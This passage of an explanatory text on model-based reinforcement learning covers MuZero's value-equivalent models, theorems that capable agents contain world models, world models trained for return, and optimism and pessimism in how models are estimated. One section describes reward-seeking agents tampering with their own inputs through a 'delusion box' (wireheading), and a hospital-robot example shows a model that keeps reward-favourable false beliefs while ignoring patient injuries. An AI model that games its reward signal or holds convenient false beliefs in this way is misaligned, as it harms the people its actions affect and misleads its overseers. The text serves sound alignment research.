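$$\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\Big|$$

This leaves out the value head, whose estimates could hide errors in the model. To evaluate a policy, they averaged the predicted sums and the real sums over the action sequences the policy would choose, then took the difference between the two averages.

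The first test used the policy that had gathered the data, for which the model should be most accurate. The error was close to zero for short sequences and grew steadily up to the training length, which was 10 steps in cart-pole and lunar lander and 5 in Breakout. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for that policy. In a later version of the paper, with 20 Breakout agents, He and colleagues extended the predictions to 50 steps and found much larger errors.

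In the second test, they took all 256 possible action sequences of a fixed length in each task (eight actions in cart-pole, four in the other two) and ranked them by how likely the agent was to choose each one. The model's error tended to be larger for less likely sequences.

A sensible agent would never choose most of those sequences, so the third test used a model saved at one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training. In cart-pole and lunar lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the agents learned later. This pattern did not appear in Breakout over five steps, perhaps because rewards there are too sparse to distinguish the policies in so few steps.

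He and colleagues then examined how these errors affect planning. In the search, they replaced the value head's estimates with random play inside the model, so that the result depended on the model itself. They ran this search with the learned model and with the true one, and either kept the policy prior or gave every action the same prior. They call the version with equal priors free search.

Free search worked much worse with the learned model than with the true model. In cart-pole after 2,000 training steps, free search with the true model kept improving as simulations increased, possibly up to 64, while with the learned model it stopped improving much earlier. With the prior restored, planning with the learned model in cart-pole improved on the policy head alone, but by less than planning with the true model. In Breakout, planning with the learned model didn't beat the policy head, and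 longer plans worsened results with the learned model but improved them with the true model. In lunar lander, planning with the learned model wasn't useful, though the plans were only four steps long and even planning with the true model couldn't beat a well-trained policy head.

### How the policy prior protects the search

The prior mattered more with the learned model than with the true one, except in Breakout, and extra simulations didn't quickly make up for its absence. He and colleagues infer from this and the ranking test that the prior both speeds up the search and keeps it among actions the agent often takes, where the model is more accurate.

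The scoring formula shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the prior gives the lift 95% and the ramp 5%, and simulations keep finding a rescaled return of 0.5 for the lift. An untried action starts with Q = 0, so the ramp's score depends entirely on the second term, which grows slowly as the search continues. The search first tries the ramp at about the hundredth simulation. A search of 50 simulations would never consider it. With equal priors, the search would try the ramp on its third simulation. (In training, MuZero adds random noise to the prior at the root, which makes neglected actions somewhat more likely to get a turn.)

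The prior reflects what earlier searches chose, so it steers the robot away from the ramp whether or not the ramp is really better. This prevents a bad plan when the model overrates the ramp, but it also keeps the robot from finding out when the ramp is better.

### Good enough for the next small change

MuZero can do well with such a model because it improves its policy gradually. The search finds a slightly better choice among familiar actions, the policy head learns it, and the new policy gathers data for further training of the model. In each round, the model needs to be accurate only for policies close to the current one. This fits the finding that search helps mainly during training.

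A large change of policy requires more of the model. If the hospital's lift broke down for a month, the robot would have to plan with the part of its model it had trained least. More simulations would help little until the robot had tried the ramp and recorded what happened. So a claim that a model is "good enough for planning" should come with a statement of which policies the planner may consider, much like the decision contract Yu and colleagues propose.

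In Go, a hundred times more search didn't expose serious faults in MuZero's model, but the policy prior guided those searches too. The results therefore show that the model holds up along plausible lines of play, not that it can evaluate arbitrary policies. He and colleagues tested only plain MuZero on three tasks, and their Breakout agents were far from fully trained. They warn against applying their conclusions to methods with additional losses, such as EfficientZero.

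Storing old data may keep a model accurate about policies the agent has abandoned. In He and colleagues' Breakout experiments, the agents kept all their data, and later models still evaluated early policies accurately. In cart-pole and lunar lander, the agents kept only their most recent 500 games, and accuracy on early policies declined. However, early Breakout policies often earn nothing, which is easy to predict, so the difference may not be due to storage alone. In all three tasks, the stored data could cover only what the agent had already tried.

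## How many tasks a model must serve before it has to be accurate

MuZero's model only has to work for one reward and a narrow range of policies, so it can be wrong about a great deal without making the agent perform worse. An agent with more tasks needs a more accurate model. The earlier shortcut model predicts a guaranteed slow delivery (worth 5), when the real outcome is equally likely to be a collision (worth 0) or a fast delivery (worth 10), yet it still gives the right expected value.

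Now suppose the robot also carries blood samples to the lab. Delay matters less there, so a slow delivery is worth 8. The shortcut is still worth 5 in reality, but the model predicts 8. Only the true probabilities give the right value for both errands. Adding the lab errand therefore forces the model to be right about collisions, even though that errand's reward also ignores injuries.

### How the set of equivalent models shrinks

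Grimm and colleagues proved the general version of this in 2020. Adding policies or functions to the requirements can remove models from the value-equivalent set but never adds any. If a model must give the right Bellman update for every policy and every function, only the true model remains, provided the model class contains it. If it doesn't, no model remains, and the designers have to settle for an approximation.

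They also worked out how fast the set shrinks when the reward is known. Take an environment with 10 states and 2 actions. A model of it needs 20 probability distributions over next states, one for each action in each state. Each distribution has 9 free numbers, because the tenth follows from the other nine, so the model has 180 free dimensions. With $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions, the equivalent models form a set of dimension at most

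$$|\mathcal{S}|\,\big(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\big)$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions. A function is independent if it isn't a weighted sum of the others. With two policies that cover both actions, five functions leave at most 10 × (20 − 2 × 5) = 100 dimensions, and ten functions leave none.

Each function adds one equation to each of the 20 distributions. The set can have the full 100 dimensions only if some weighted sum of the five functions is a constant, which every model predicts correctly anyway. Otherwise at most 80 dimensions remain, and nine functions are enough to determine the model. But if the only policy always takes the first action, the second action's 90 numbers stay free no matter how many functions the designers add.

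The number of independent value functions needed to determine a model grows with the number of states. A robot whose world consists of 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states, so an unrestricted model of that world would need about a billion independent functions. A model with built-in structure, such as the assumption that lamps don't affect lifts, would need fewer. Each task supplies a value function for every policy, but similar tasks supply similar functions. Most agents' tasks will therefore determine their models only in part, and complete determination is a limiting case.

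### What one reward puts into a network

The collapse result describes models that satisfy every equation exactly. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) reports measurements of what trained networks contain. The main environment has four slowly changing variables that matter to the task. A fixed formula combines them with a distractor that varies much more to produce a 64 × 64 image. Vakalis trained a model similar to DreamerV3 to reconstruct the images and to predict a task target from its internal code. She then froze the model and tested how well a linear readout could recover the four variables from the code.

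The score is R², the share of the variation that the readout explains. A linear readout of the images scored about 0.85, so the information was available to the model. The code scored 0.765 for the full set of four variables when all four were the target, but only 0.10 when the target was a single scalar value, a fixed weighted sum of the four. The scalar target still had an effect, since the readout recovered that weighted sum with an R² of 0.487.

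The two conditions also differed in how the model encoded and predicted its target. Vakalis therefore ran a test that varied only the number of independent weighted sums in the target. The number of variables in the code matched the number of sums, from one to four. It also matched, on average over three runs, when the model made these predictions through its value head. Giving a single target more weight in the loss didn't add a second variable.

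Vakalis calls the number of independent targets the *supervision rank*:

$$r_{\text{sup}} = \operatorname{rank}\big(U^\top \Sigma_L U\big)$$

Here $\Sigma_L$ is the covariance matrix of the task variables, and each column of $U$ holds the weights for one target. A robot that predicts the time to the pharmacy in both minutes and seconds has two targets but a supervision rank of one. The result shows that a model may learn little from a single value function. This is consistent with value equivalence, which lets designers choose as many functions as they like.

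However, a model also learns from sources other than reward. In another environment, where the four variables were easy to read from every image, a model trained only to reconstruct the images contained all four. Adding one value target or a whole family of them did not change the count. In every paired run, the agent with the single value target earned at least 90% as much reward as the agent with the full family. Memory can also preserve a cue that appears only briefly, and a model can infer something like friction from how objects move over time. So a delivery robot that reconstructs its camera images may represent patients even if its reward does not depend on them.

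Reconstruction has its own bias, which in the main experiment favoured the distractor. Training on observations can also miss information in the data. In an exploratory test, a hidden coefficient controlled how strongly each observation depended on the one before. A simple statistical method recovered the coefficient from the input sequences with an R² of 0.81, but Vakalis couldn't recover it from any part of the trained models' states. Learning it would have reduced the prediction loss by only about 0.3%. When she added the coefficient as an explicit target, one run learned it well, but another memorised its training episodes until she raised the target's weight tenfold.

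The experiments used small models in artificial environments built so that the right answer is known, and Vakalis makes no claim about natural images. A linear readout can miss information that the code holds in a nonlinear form. The scalar target had a rank of one by construction, whereas a real reward may depend nonlinearly on several variables and teach the model more than one of them. A code can also contain a variable while the model predicts that variable's future badly. The experiments support the idea that varied targets teach a model more, but the exact one-for-one count may not hold elsewhere.

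### What success at many goals implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent succeeds at enough multi-step goals, an outsider can compute the environment's transition probabilities from its policy alone. The proof makes no assumption about how the agent was built, so it covers model-free agents too.

The environment must have a finite number of states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that don't change over time. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and it must see the full state. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the lobby, trying the lift and being upstairs on the next step, or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal ψ of depth up to $n$, the agent must satisfy

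$$P(\psi \mid \pi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi')$$

This is the theorem's regret condition. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible chance of success, so an agent with δ = 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as an ideal one. If the policy is deterministic, it then determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$, with

$$|\hat{P} - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

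In the proof, the estimate comes from the agent's choices between two bets. Suppose an observer asks the hospital robot to try the lift 50 times, returning to the lobby after each try. The robot can fulfil the request either by flashing a green light and then getting on at most $r$ times, or by flashing a blue light and then getting on more than $r$ times. The observer repeats the request with different values of $r$. If the lift has room with probability 0.8, an ideal robot flashes blue up to $r$ = 39 and green from $r$ = 40, because 40 is the median number of successes. The observer divides 40 by 50 to get the probability.

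Each try involves two sub-goals, so with the initial flash this goal has a depth of 101. For an ideal robot, the bound guarantees an estimate within 0.057 of the true value. For a robot that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the guarantee loosens to 0.18, but it tightens to 0.018 if the depth rises to 10,001. So even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model if it achieves a tenth of the best possible rate on long enough goals.

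Meeting the condition for every goal is a demanding requirement, but the proof uses only a small selection of goals. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent that Richens and colleagues trained failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that simpler goals are enough. An observer can ask the robot to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the lift has room with probability 0.8, an ideal robot would choose seven successes in a row (21% likely) over one failure (20%), but one failure over eight successes in a row (17%). From those two choices alone, the observer can infer that the probability is between 0.797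 and 0.812.

Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below 0.5. At δ = 0.5, a robot could choose between the two bets by coin toss every time, and its choices would reveal nothing.

### What the recovered model can leave out

The robot's model can leave out rare events. Suppose a trip down the corridor ends in a collision with probability 0.001. At depth 101, the bound allows an error of 0.0045 in the estimate of that probability, even for an ideal robot, which is larger than the probability itself. In 50 trips the most likely number of collisions is zero, so a robot whose model gave collisions zero probability would make the same bets as one whose model had the true value. To achieve longer goals or a higher success rate, the robot would have to account for rarer events.

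An agent that pursues only immediate goals may need no model. It has to know which action is most likely to work on the next step, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, its choices give no useful bounds on the transition probabilities.

The theorem also shows only that the policy contains the information, which the agent might not use to plan. Richens and colleagues make no claim about what the agent believes, but they describe a version of the theorem that comes closer to belief. If an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. An observer who could give the robot a wide range of goals might therefore find out whether it expects collisions, which its delivery routes don't reveal.

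Cifuentes proves that the result still holds when the agent can't see the full state, as long as the goals refer to the true state. This is odd, because the agent may achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals refer only to observations, even an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying world, and Cifuentes leaves open how much of that world an observer could then recover. A robot whose goals refer only to what its cameras show might therefore predict the camera images accurately while being wrong about the ward.

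The theorem's goals also cover everything in the state, including things no hospital would ask for. If the state records injuries, a robot meets the theorem's condition only if it could bet competently on how many injuries 50 trips would cause. There is no reason to expect that ability from a robot trained only on deliveries, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that its model of injuries is accurate.

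### What robustness to change implies

Tasks can also vary through changes to the environment while the agent's objective stays the same. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision and receives a utility score. An experimenter intervenes on the environment by fixing a variable at some value, altering it by a set rule, or choosing at random among such changes. The agent knows which intervention is in force. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls below the best possible.

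If the regret is zero under all these interventions, the agent's decisions are enough to recover the full causal structure and the probabilities of all the variables that directly or indirectly affect its utility. If the regret is at most some small δ, the recovered model's errors grow in proportion to δ, and the model may omit weak causal links.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates the method with an agent that chooses between two treatments. A hidden condition determines which one works, and the experimenter sets the share of patients who have it. Say treatment A cures 90% of patients with the condition and 30% of the others, while treatment B cures 60% of both groups. An optimal agent switches from B to A when the share passes one half. That switching point gives the observer one equation relating the cure rates, and other interventions give the remaining equations.

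The theorem assumes that the observer knows the utility function and that the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities. It also excludes exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but never its average. The most restrictive assumption is that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environmental variables that determine its utility. This excludes a robot that moves through a ward, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.

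If the theorem applies here, a delivery robot that coped with every intervention would have to model collisions. A collision affects the reward by losing the parcel, and the hospital might one day fit a lock that keeps the parcel safe. The robot wouldn't have to model injuries, because they result from collisions but don't affect the reward, so the theorem doesn't recover them. Robustness makes the model more accurate about the causes of reward, but the model can still omit side effects.

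### The same dispute about perception

Perception researchers have had a similar debate about evolution. Hoffman, Singh and Mark, in *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?*, report evolutionary games and genetic algorithms in which perceptions tuned to fitness could drive accurate ones to extinction. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, use the example of a frog to explain why having several goals can favor accuracy. The frog's eggs need moderately salty water, so when it lays them it doesn't have to distinguish pools that are too salty from pools that are too fresh. But if it also eats larvae that live in fresh water, it has to tell those pools apart. In the paper's simulations, the fittest perceptual systems became more accurate as the number of independent goals grew. The argument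 assumes that perception stays the same when the goal changes, as it would for a robot that used one world model for all its tasks. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a result that is compatible with both views. When a fixed perceptual system has enough capacity, selection preserves the distinctions that the tasks require, while distinctions that no task uses can disappear without reducing fitness.

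### What no task asks about

The number of tasks is thus a poor guide to a model's accuracy, because accuracy depends on which differences between outcomes affect the tasks. Suppose that half of the collisions on the hospital shortcut injure a patient and the other half are harmless. The parcel is lost either way, so every errand gives both kinds of collision the same value. Parcels and blood samples together still require the model to predict a collision half the time, but it can treat every collision as harmless, even if a thousand more errands of this sort are added.

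The model would need to account for injuries if they affected the robot's errands. If staff stopped the robot for an hour after each injury, later deliveries would be late, and a model that ignored injuries would get the values wrong. The hospital could also add a task that depends on injuries directly, such as fetching a nurse when a patient is hurt, or train the model to predict injuries as a separate target. Either change could be enough to make the model distinguish the two kinds of collision. But nobody would see the need for such a change from the robot's record on its existing errands, because failing to make the distinction never causes it to miss a delivery.

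## Training the model directly for return, and errors that pay

Value-aware losses and MuZero still train the model to predict something, even if only a value. The strongest form of goal-shaping drops that requirement and changes the model's parameters in whatever direction raises the return. Training therefore keeps predictions that help the agent earn reward, whether or not they are true.

### Differentiating the return through the planner

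The parameters θ affect the return only indirectly. They determine Q*, the optimal action values inside the model, which give the return that each action leads to from each state. The policy π follows from Q*, and the policy earns a return J in the world. Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2021), in *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, follow this chain backwards to find how a small change in each parameter would change the return:

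$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi}\cdot\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Q^*}\cdot\frac{\partial Q^*}{\partial \theta}$$

An agent can estimate ∂J/∂π from real experience, and ∂π/∂Q* is simple to compute if the policy shifts smoothly towards better actions. ∂Q*/∂θ is harder, because Q* is the result of many Bellman updates, and differentiating through all of them takes a lot of computation. The implicit function theorem avoids this by giving the derivative from only the equation that the final values satisfy.

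Suppose the hospital robot's model gives the lift a probability q of having room. Under the lift policy, the lobby's value satisfies v = −1 + 0.9 × (10q + (1 − q)v). A small rise in q raises the right-hand side directly and also through v, and solving for the combined effect gives

$$\frac{dv}{dq} = \frac{0.9\,(10 - v)}{1 - 0.9\,(1-q)}$$

At the true values, q = 0.8 and v = 7.56, this is about 2.7, so raising q by 0.01 raises the lobby's value by nearly 0.03.

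Whether training raises q depends on the robot's actual return. Suppose the ramp is worth 7.8, slightly more than the lift. Because the two values are so close, a smooth policy still takes the lift fairly often. Training can therefore raise the return by pushing q below 0.8, which makes the lift look worse than it is, so the robot takes it less often. The lowered prediction is a *reward-favourable error*, a false prediction that persists because it raised the training objective.

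The practical version of the method weakens this incentive. Nikishin and colleagues found that training on the return took more samples, so when using neural networks, they train the model to produce action values that satisfy the Bellman equation on recorded transitions. An exaggerated value for the lift then counts as an error. The model's other predictions are still unconstrained, because any model whose Bellman update leaves the true Q* unchanged is an equally good solution. On a two-state problem, the method learned a deterministic model that differed greatly from the real environment but had the same optimal action values.

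On cart-pole, they compared this method with training on squared prediction error, using very small model networks. The models trained for control predicted the next state worse than an untrained network did, but their agents got higher returns than agents using accuracy-trained models. In one run with a single hidden unit, the agent reached the optimal return of 500 while its model predicted a nearly constant cart velocity and unrealistic cart positions. An accuracy-trained model of the same size used its capacity to follow fluctuations in velocity, and its agent got a far lower return.

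These cart-pole errors may not be reward-favourable. If the cart's predicted position didn't affect the action values, correcting it would leave the objective unchanged, whereas correcting the underrated lift would lower the return. A designer can't distinguish these cases by the size of the prediction error, but can do so by correcting the prediction and checking whether the objective falls.

### A bound that the model and the policy share

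Training on the return inside the model would save real experience, but the model could then raise its score without limit by predicting that everything goes well. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, add a penalty for unrealistic transitions. They prove that for positive rewards, and for any policy π and any model $\hat p$,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat p,\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big((1-\gamma)\log r_t + \log\frac{p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{\hat p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)} - (1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma)\Big)\Big]$$

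The left side is the logarithm of the real return. The right side is an average over trajectories that the model generates, and it is a lower bound on the left side. Training changes the policy and the model together to raise this bound. The proof rewrites the real return as a weighted average over the model's trajectories, then uses the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

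For a single step, the inequality becomes log E[R] ≥ Ê[log R + log(p/$\hat p$)], where Ê is the average under the model's predictions. Suppose the robot gets 10 if the lift has room and 5 if it doesn't, with a real average of 9.

| Model's probability that the lift has room | Return the model predicts | Floor under the real return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (true) | 9.00 | 8.71 |
| 0.889 | 9.44 | 9.00 |
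| 1.0 | 10.00 | 8.00 |

A mildly optimistic model gives the highest floor. Its probabilities are the true ones multiplied by each outcome's return and then rescaled, which gives odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of 0.889 for the better outcome. Its predicted return of 9.44 is too high, but the penalty brings the total back to 9. Eysenbach and colleagues derive the same rule for whole trajectories, but only for a more complicated version of the bound, for which they don't yet have an algorithm. Wei and colleagues describe another method that fits a return-weighted model of this form, because it allows a less noisy estimate of the real return once the weighting is corrected for.

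Because p is unknown, the agent trains a classifier to distinguish recorded next states from ones the model generated after the same state and action. If C is the classifier's probability that a transition is real, log(C/(1 − C)) estimates the penalty term. For example, if the model always puts the robot upstairs, recorded transitions make up 0.8/1.8, or 44%, of those that end upstairs. The ratio of 44 to 56 gives the true probability of 0.8, and its logarithm is a penalty of −0.22. The model is trained to generate next states that have a high value and that the classifier rates as likely to be real. If the classifier is imperfect, the floor is no longer guaranteed.

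In a 10 × 10 grid where random noise pushed the agent to neighbouring cells with equal probability, the learned model predicted that the noise would push the agent towards the goal. The agent learned the task faster than Q-learning did with a perfect model. This is good evidence that a false model can speed up learning, at least in a small problem with sparse reward. A second grid experiment tested the penalty by forcing the model to make the same prediction for all nine cells in each block, so it could not represent the obstacles precisely. The agent avoided the obstacles and reached the goal with the penalty, but tried to go through a wall without it.

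The penalty hurt performance on simulated robots because it discouraged the agent from visiting states where the model was inaccurate and could have improved. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore removed the penalty from the policy's reward and kept it only in the model's training, which gives up the guarantee. This version matched MBPO, the Dyna-style agent with a likelihood-trained model, on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute the manipulation results to more accurate predictions, so those results are weak evidence for optimism.

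The learned models were still visibly optimistic. In a pushing task, the model predicted that the puck would slide towards the robot's arm before the arm had touched it. On half-cheetah, the model made the robot more likely to stay upright after tripping than it was in the simulator. Both simulators are deterministic, so in theory the learned models should have been exact. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that limited capacity left the networks uncertain, which allowed the training objective to shift their predictions towards high returns.

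### A bonus for models that promise more

Reward-biased maximum likelihood, which Kumar and Becker proposed in 1982, keeps the ordinary fit to the data but adds a bonus for models in which the agent could earn more. Hung, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, describe the bonus as a term added to the log-likelihood:

$$\hat\theta_t = \arg\max_\theta \Big[\sum_{i} \log \hat p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i,a_i) + \alpha(t)\,J^*(\theta)\Big]$$

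Here $J^*(\theta)$ is the highest long-run average reward the agent could earn if θ were true, and α(t) is the weight of the bonus after t steps.

Suppose one model gives an option a 0.5 chance of success, another gives it 0.8, and 6 of 10 trials succeeded. The log-likelihood is 10 log 0.5 = −6.93 for the first model and 6 log 0.8 + 4 log 0.2 = −7.78 for the second, so plain maximum likelihood selects the first. If we add a bonus of α times the predicted chance of success, the second model gains 0.3α on the first. This exceeds the 0.85 gap in log-likelihood when α is above about 2.8, and the second model is then selected. If the true chance is 0.5, the agent now has a false model that maximum likelihood would have rejected. After 60 successes in 100 trials, the gap is ten times as large, and α must exceed about 28.

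Which model is selected therefore depends on how fast α grows with the number of trials, t. If α = √t, it is about 3.2 at 10 trials and 10 at 100, which is enough to select the false, more optimistic model at first but not later. If α = 0.3t, it is 3 and then 30, which is enough to select the false model both times.

### Why optimism can be sound

The bonus corrects a bias that maximum likelihood has when an agent gathers its own data. Suppose the robot estimates the ramp's value at 6 when the true value is 7.8. It keeps taking the lift, and everything it observes agrees with its model. If it instead estimates the ramp's value at 9, it takes the ramp and soon learns the true value. Exploration therefore removes overestimates but can leave underestimates in place indefinitely.

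Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020) set out the general argument in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*. Once the agent settles on a policy, its model is accurate for that policy and so predicts its return correctly. That return can't exceed the best attainable return, and with plain maximum likelihood it is often lower. A suitable bonus ensures that the settled model predicts at least the best attainable return. Since the policy earns the return the model predicts, it must be optimal. The model may still be wrong about actions the agent has stopped taking.

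For this to work, α(t) must grow without limit but more slowly than the number of observations. The bonus then drives exploration early and gradually loses influence, as *Exploration Through Reward Biasing* (2019) describes. Mete and colleagues (2020) use a weight that grows with the logarithm of time, and prove that the total reward lost relative to the best policy also grows only logarithmically. In their simulations, the method outperformed UCRL2 and Thompson sampling, two established exploration methods.

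Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, apply the idea to two large agents, DreamerV3 and STORM. Ordinary policy-gradient training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. They apply the same formula to the model's transitions by adding the loss

$$-\alpha \sum_{\ell} A_\ell \,\log \hat p(s_{\ell+1}\mid s_\ell,a_\ell)$$

where $A_\ell$ measures how much better than expected an imagined trajectory turned out from step ℓ. Imagined next states that lead to high returns become more likely in the model. (A small extra term keeps the predictions from becoming too certain.)

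On 26 Atari games with about two hours of play each, this raised DreamerV3's mean score from 97% to 153% of the human level. Two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 54 of the 55 points gained. Mean scores rose in 14 of the 26 games and fell in 11. Krull's median score fell from 8,955 to 7,215, so a few very good runs produced its gain. STORM's gain was much smaller, from 76% to 81%. Optimism did help on some tasks with sparse reward, where exploration should matter most, such as swinging up a pole when there is no reward until it is nearly upright.

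The theory requires the weight to fade relative to the data, but it was held constant at 0.0001 per observation. Mete and colleagues acknowledge that a constant is probably too simple. A weight of 0.1 ruined learning on the pole task. At 0.0001, the lasting distortion may be too small to matter, but no convergence proof covers this version.

### When experience doesn't correct the error

An optimistic prediction gets corrected only if the agent tries the option. A robot that has stopped learning may keep an optimistic prediction about a route it never takes, and a policy prior like MuZero's can stop the search from considering an option even when the model's estimate of it is too high. The underrated lift has the same problem, because the robot takes the lift less often as training pushes q down, and so gathers less evidence about it.

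A single trial can do permanent harm. The 2020 proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other in finite expected time, whatever policy it follows. A flight of stairs breaks this assumption if the robot can't recover from a fall. Suppose the robot believes it has a 0.8 chance of getting down safely, but the true chance is 0.5. Its first attempt then has a 0.5 chance of ending in a fall that reveals the error but destroys the robot. An injury to a patient may also be permanent.

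Even plenty of experience can also fail to correct a model's error if the reward does not penalize it. Suppose the hospital's robot must slow down whenever its model predicts more than a 1% chance of meeting someone in the ward corridor. The true chance is 5%, and at full speed every such meeting causes a collision in which the parcel is lost. The reward counts the lost parcel but ignores injuries. A slow trip takes three minutes and earns 10 − 3 = 7, while a fast one takes one minute and earns 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 on average.

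If the model predicts 1% instead of 5%, the robot never slows down and earns an extra 1.5 per trip. The false prediction lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.041 per trip. If training maximises the log-likelihood plus w times the real return, any w above about 0.028 favours the false model. The robot meets someone on one trip in twenty, which gives it enough evidence to learn the true rate, but more trips don't correct the error because the gain in return and the loss in likelihood grow together. If w shrank as the data accumulated, training would eventually favour the accurate model. If the designers trained on return alone, the objective would not penalise the error.

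With a penalty of 100 for every collision, fast trips would earn 3.5 on average, and the same false prediction would lower the return by 3.5 per trip instead of raising it by 1.5. Training for return would then favour a prediction high enough to make the robot slow down. So such training can support an accurate belief about collisions, but only if the designers have included the harm in the reward.

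### Pessimism when the data are fixed

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't try an option to see whether the model's prediction is right. Optimism is then no longer justified, and designers bias predictions or rewards toward pessimism instead. Wei and colleagues note that the model in this setting usually stays fixed after its initial training, so designers add pessimistic penalties to keep the policy from exploiting the model's errors.

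In the two-model example, suppose 8 of 10 recorded trials succeeded. The log-likelihood is 1.93 higher for 0.8 than for 0.5, but subtracting α times the predicted chance of success from each model's log-likelihood gives 0.5 the higher score if α is above 6.4. Choosing 0.5 avoids a disappointment if that is the true chance, but if the true chance is 0.8, the agent may pass up a good option and never find out. This risk is acceptable when failures are much worse than missed opportunities.

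Eysenbach and colleagues note that earlier researchers found penalties for model error critical in offline learning. Their own classifier penalty is similar, but it hurt performance on the robot tasks, where the agent could still collect data. Whether to penalise unfamiliar transitions therefore depends on whether the agent can safely learn from them.

Pessimism about reward protects only the outcomes that the reward measures. A model that underestimates the robot's deliveries can still wrongly predict that nobody will get hurt. A penalty on transitions unlike those in the data could help more, since it doesn't depend on the reward, but it would not apply to a busy corridor that appears often in the data.

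### False beliefs and false inputs

Reward-favourable errors resemble a different problem, in which an agent tampers with its own inputs. Ring and Orseau study this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* using an imaginary device, the *delusion box*, which the agent can program to alter anything it observes, including its reward.

They consider idealised agents with four aims. An agent that seeks reward programs the box to output the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without the box, it will start using the box by the time it assigns the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − $\bar r$). For $\bar r$ = 0.6, this threshold is 71%. An agent that seeks a particular observation uses the box to produce that observation, and one that seeks to predict its inputs uses it to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids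 using the box constantly, because the box hides the part of the world it could still learn about. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, includes a grid with one tile that lets the agent replace its reward with a number around 10¹⁶.

The reward-seeking agent uses the box because it correctly believes the box will raise its reward signal. It doesn't need to deceive itself, and Ring and Orseau note that it can still receive other information from the world. The corridor robot has the opposite fault. Its cameras and reward signal work as the designers intended, but its prediction about the corridor is false, so checking its sensors for tampering would not reveal the problem.

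Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replied that designers can avoid the delusion box by computing the agent's utility from its learned model of the world instead of from its observations. In one example, the agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts the next value of an observable variable, which stays the same for four steps and then takes a random value. By watching the variable, the agent can be sure of three predictions in four and guess the other, for an average of 0.875 points per step. Using the box would hide the variable and lower the average to 0.5, so the agent leaves its inputs unaltered.

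Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove this for a broad class of agents. The designers also have to specify the utility in terms that match something in a model the agent hasn't learned yet. In a deterministic world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need to observe, so under this argument it would have no reason to avoid the box.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that the remedy also depends on the model being accurate. His example is someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. Hibbard's agent selects the model that is most probable given its history, without regard to utility. If the designers instead trained the model to raise the utility computed from it, the corridor robot could get the highest score for "deliveries without injuries" by predicting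 an empty corridor, even without a delusion box.

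## Whether an agent that acts well by its own distorted model is aligned

Suppose the hospital learns that its robot has been driving down the ward corridor at full speed, and corrects the robot's goal. The planner now counts every collision as a loss of 100, which is the hospital's actual loss. Nobody retrains the world model, which still predicts a 1% chance of meeting someone in the corridor when the true chance is 5%. By that model, a fast trip is worth 0.99 × 10 − 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 7.9 and a slow one is worth 7, so the robot keeps driving at full speed, even though a fast trip is really worth 3.5. Is the robot aligned if it weighs what the hospital cares about and chooses what its model predicts is best for the hospital?

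### Trying to do what the principal wants

An agent that acts well by its own distorted model is aligned under a well-known definition. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Paul Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, a property he calls *intent alignment* in an interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP. He compares such an AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or not realise that the employer would mind it. These are failures of knowledge or ability, and the definition concerns only motives, so learning more would make the assistant better at helping but not more aligned.

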